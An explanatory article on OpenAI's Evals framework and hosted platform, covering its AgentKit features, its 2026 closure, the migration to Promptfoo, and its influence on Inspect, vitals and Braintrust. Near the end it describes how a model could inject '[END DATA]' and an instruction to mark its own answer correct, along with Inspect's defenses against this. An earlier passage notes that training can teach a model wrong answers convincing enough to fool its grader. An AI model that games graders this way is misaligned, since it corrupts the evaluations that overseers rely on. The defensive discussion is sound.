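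In July 2025, OpenAI stopped updating simple-evals for new models and kept it only to host the code for SimpleQA, BrowseComp and HealthBench. It put some of its harder tests in another repository, Frontier Evals. These include PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to reproduce published machine learning research, and SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance software jobs. The repository's page lists 11 contributors.

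## OpenAI's hosted version and the framework's influence on other tools

OpenAI launched a hosted version of Evals on 1 October 2024, shortly before public contributions to the registry almost stopped. Customers could now build and run tests on OpenAI's website without installing the framework. Developers who only wanted private tests had less reason to use the GitHub version, though there is no evidence that the new product caused the decline in contributions.

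### From beta to AgentKit

OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) introduced the platform in beta as one of three tools for distillation, which trains a small, cheap model on the outputs of a larger one. In OpenAI's example, a developer writes an eval for GPT-4o mini, saves GPT-4o's answers to real requests and trains the smaller model on them. The developer then reruns the eval to help decide whether to deploy the trained model.

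The saved answers could also serve as test data, but if the same requests were in both the training data and the eval, the small model could score well by memorizing the answers. An eval that used GPT-4o's answers as references would measure agreement with GPT-4o, even where GPT-4o was wrong.

OpenAI charged its standard model prices for the tokens each run used. Until the end of 2024, developers could get up to seven free runs a week if they shared their evals with OpenAI, which would use them to improve and evaluate future models. OpenAI had similarly offered GPT-4 access in exchange for contributions to the registry. Sharing evals privately kept the answers off the public web but prevented other developers from inspecting or reusing the tests.

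OpenAI added the Evals API on 8 April 2025 (Investing.com, *OpenAI introduces Evals API for streamlined workflow integration*, 2025). The API let customers define tests and start runs from their own code, for example whenever an engineer changed a prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*, it also worked with other companies' models that supported OpenAI's Chat Completions API format.

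In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced four more features, alongside new tools for building agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps):

- Datasets let customers build up a test set over time, using automatic grades and human annotations.
- Trace grading assessed the steps an agent took.
- Prompt optimization generated new prompts from the grades and annotations.
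- Third-party model support let customers evaluate other companies' models on the platform.

The last feature overlaps with what The Decoder had reported in April, so the earlier support was presumably narrower.

Trace grading could catch failures that a check of the final answer would miss, such as a customer service agent refunding the right amount without first checking who the customer was. Prompt optimization created a need for test items that hadn't been used in tuning, because a prompt tuned on one set of samples might do better on those samples than on others.

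### How a hosted eval worked

The example in OpenAI's guide sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". The author first defines a schema, which specifies the fields in each test item. Here, the fields are the text of the ticket and the correct label, which a person supplies. One line of the data file looks like this:

```
{"item": {"ticket_text": "I'm in vim and I can't quit!",
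          "correct_label": "Software"}}
```

The author then sets one or more graders as the testing criteria. To start a run, the author names a model and supplies a prompt with a placeholder for the ticket. The platform fills in the placeholder for each item, collects the model's replies and counts how many passed, failed or caused an error.

Most of this would have been familiar to users of the framework, which also stores samples in JSONL files and compares replies with reference answers. The main difference was that the platform attached the prompt to the run, whereas the framework's simpler evals include the full prompt in every sample. A customer could therefore compare two prompts, or give each model one that suited it, without changing the test data. The framework's solvers also keep the prompt separate from the test data.

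OpenAI offered five basic types of grader:

| Grader | How it decides | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Compares the reply with a fixed text | Rejects "Hardware." because of the period |
| Text similarity | Measures how close the reply is to a reference | Passes a wrong answer with similar wording |
| Label model | A model assigns a label, and the author decides which labels pass | Assigns the wrong label |
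| Score model | A model gives a number, which the platform compares with a threshold | Scores an answer too generously |
| Python | Runs the customer's own code | Contains a bug |

A text similarity grader can easily score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The flight leaves at nine". A grader that measured the share of reference words in the reply would give 80 percent to the wrong reply "The flight leaves at ten" and 40 percent to the correct reply "It departs at nine". OpenAI also offered cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. This should handle rewording better, but it may still give the wrong reply a high score because "nine" and "ten" are close in meaning.

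The label model grader was the nearest equivalent to the framework's model grading. OpenAI required the grader model to support structured outputs, so developers could hold it to a fixed format, which should have made unreadable verdicts rare. The Python grader let customers write their own grading code, which OpenAI had not accepted from contributors to the registry.

Developers could also use several of these graders in reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce answers that a grader scores highly. Using the same grader for training and testing is risky. The grader in the earlier calculation passes 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, so a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent scores 69 percent. If training teaches the model to write more convincing wrong answers, and the grader passes 60 percent of them, the score rises to 81 percent although the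 model is no more accurate.

### The closure

OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026, less than eight months after AgentKit, that it was closing the platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evals would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API would shut down on 30 November. Customers had almost six months to move, but could edit their evals for only the first five.

The shutdown probably happened on time, although OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed it. On 1 December, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described it as scheduled for 30 November. OpenAI had kept to its announced date for another hosted product, the Assistants API, which closed on 26 August according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

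Gonzales warned that a test that never runs can be harder to notice than one that fails. A company whose release process treats a missing result as a pass could release a faulty product without warning. Developers still needed such tests. On 25 September, five weeks before the platform became read-only, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made two GPT-6 models worse at understanding images, and advised affected developers to rerun their evaluations.

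OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice. Prompt objects were due to close on the same day, and in a forum thread about them, *Deprecation notice*, one user wrote that OpenAI "hasn't really explained it". The user thought OpenAI was dropping hosted dashboard tools and leaving developers to keep their settings in their own code. That explanation fits Evals, prompt objects and Agent Builder, a visual tool that was also due to close on 30 November. But in September OpenAI launched an Agents API that manages agents' sessions for developers, so it was still willing to host some services.

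Two other explanations seem at least as plausible. OpenAI had agreed in March to buy Promptfoo, a company with its own evaluation tool, and may not have wanted to maintain two. It had also begun closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in May, and fine-tuning was the main use it had described for Evals at launch.

Technical problems may also have contributed to the closure. Threads on OpenAI's developer forum, some still active in early 2026, describe a failing dashboard and evals created through the API that customers couldn't open in the dashboard. The most viewed complaint, with about 2,000 views, was about an invalid reasoning setting for a GPT-5 model. Customers deciding whether to upgrade need the testing platform to work with new models straight away. But the threads don't show how common these problems were, and none links them to the closure.

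The shutdown does not cover the framework or the registry, but OpenAI's retirement of older models affects both. The launch version of GPT-4 remained available until 26 March 2026, nearly three years longer than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI scheduled the standard gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo models to be retired on 23 October. If they were retired on schedule, the command in OpenAI's spider-sql demonstration no longer works without a change of model, and nobody can use OpenAI's API to rerun the registry's evals on the models whose weaknesses contributors had tried to expose.

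### Moving to Promptfoo

OpenAI recommended that customers move to Promptfoo's open-source tool for testing AI applications and red-teaming them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. When OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, it said it would integrate security testing and evaluation into Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents.

In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells customers to recreate their prompts, model settings, test cases and scoring rules in a YAML file. They can keep the file with their application's code and run the tests on their own machines or automatically when the code changes. This setup resembles the original framework much more than the hosted platform. It also protects customers from another dashboard closure, although they still depend on whichever company supplies the model.

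Customers have to do much of the work by hand:

- They must rebuild each grader as a Promptfoo "assertion" and check that it behaves as expected.
- They must set up any tools, agents or custom model connections that the new file doesn't include.
- They must run the tests again, because a new Promptfoo run is separate from their earlier results.

OpenAI warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems and advises customers to validate any rebuilt grader before using it to detect regressions. It is better to give both graders the same saved answers and compare their verdicts one by one than to compare only their pass rates, which can match even when the graders disagree. If each grader passed 80 of the same 100 answers, they could still disagree on as many as 40, because the new grader might pass all 20 that the old one failed and fail 20 that the old one passed.

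The guide seems to have originally described a button for exporting an eval as a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration. In *Deprecation notice*, cboisen asked where to find it. The export option that cboisen found apparently produced only a JSONL file. A user signing as Mark G. explained that such a file holds the results of a finished run and isn't enough to recreate the eval. He also asked whether cboisen was using the platform or the older GitHub framework, so the shared name was still causing confusion. The current guide covers only manual migration.

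The thread has 835 views and six replies, the last from early July. That is a fairly quiet response, but large customers may have complained to OpenAI directly.

### What other tools took from the framework

Promptfoo was using part of OpenAI's framework well before customers had to migrate to it. Its "model-graded-closedqa" check has a language model judge, Y or N, whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being clear and free of hedging. According to Promptfoo's *Model-graded Closed QA*, the check uses the closed QA prompt from OpenAI's public evals.

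UK AISI based the solvers in Inspect, its evaluation software, on those in OpenAI Evals and says so, which makes the evidence there direct too. Inspect's overall structure is also similar:

| | The framework | The hosted platform | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Samples, usually with "input" and "ideal" | Items with fields that the author defines | Samples, usually with "input" and "target" |
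| What attempts the task | A completion function or solver | A model with a prompt | A solver |
| What scores the result | A template or custom code | Graders | Scorers |

The similarities in data and scoring are much weaker evidence of influence than UK AISI's acknowledgment. Any test with right answers needs questions, reference answers and a scoring rule, and researchers had built tests that way long before 2023.

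Inspect's main grading prompt probably also comes from OpenAI. An earlier version survives in vitals, an R package, where a comment in *R/scorer-model.R* identifies Inspect's code as the basis for the prompt. The grader receives a task, a submission and a criterion, followed by the question "Does the submission meet the criterion?" Graders make the same judgment with OpenAI's closed QA prompt, which Promptfoo uses for its check, but the required verdicts differ. In vitals, the grader answers C (correct) or I (incorrect), with P (partly correct) as an optional third verdict. The comment names Inspect but not OpenAI as a source, so it supports the link between vitals and Inspect but not the one between Inspect and OpenAI.

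Braintrust, which makes tools for evaluating AI products, includes a scorer called ClosedQA in its autoevals library. According to Braintrust's *Namespace*, the scorer uses a model's built-in knowledge to check whether a reply answers the question, with optional criteria and a setting for step-by-step reasoning. The scorer's name and options suggest that it came from OpenAI Evals, but this is weaker evidence than Promptfoo's explicit statement.

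### What Inspect added

A solver in Inspect can be anything from a single model call to an agent that uses tools over many turns. UK AISI's two introductory examples are a set of factual questions and a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Inspect can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits any damage they cause.

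Inspect also works with more models without extra code. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists built-in support for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and others, and for models run on the user's own machine. Connecting Claude to OpenAI's framework took custom code. Inspect also includes a log viewer, so users can examine individual answers more easily than by reading through a log file.

Inspect's graders now have better protection against manipulation. Earlier versions of the grading prompt put the material to be graded between two fixed markers, [BEGIN DATA] and [END DATA]. A model could write [END DATA] in its answer, followed by an instruction to mark the answer correct. The grader might then treat that instruction as part of its own prompt.

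UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes three defenses in Inspect. Inspect adds a random eight-character code to the markers around each field and tells the grader to treat any marker without the code as part of the answer. The model has almost no chance of guessing the code, because it has about 4.3 billion possible values and Inspect generates it only after the model has answered. Inspect also alters any copies of the old markers in the answer, and it uses the last grade in the grader's reply, in case the grader repeats a false one earlier.

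These defenses make the default prompts about 150 tokens longer. Inspect also can't save money by reusing the grader's earlier responses, because the code changes with each request. A plausible but wrong argument could still mislead the grader, since the code protects only the boundaries of the answer. The copy of the prompt in the vitals file from June 2025 still has the fixed markers and no random code, so it has the same weakness as the original.

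Inspect and OpenAI's framework also treat unreadable verdicts differently. Suppose a grader passes 80 answers out of 100, fails 10 and gives an unreadable verdict on the other 10. OpenAI's framework gives those 10 the lowest score and reports 80 percent. Inspect leaves them unscored and reports 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. Inspect's method is fairer if unreadable verdicts occur at random, but it can overstate a model's score if they occur mostly on the model's worst answers.

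The vitals package copies Inspect's division into datasets, solvers and scorers, as well as its prompt.
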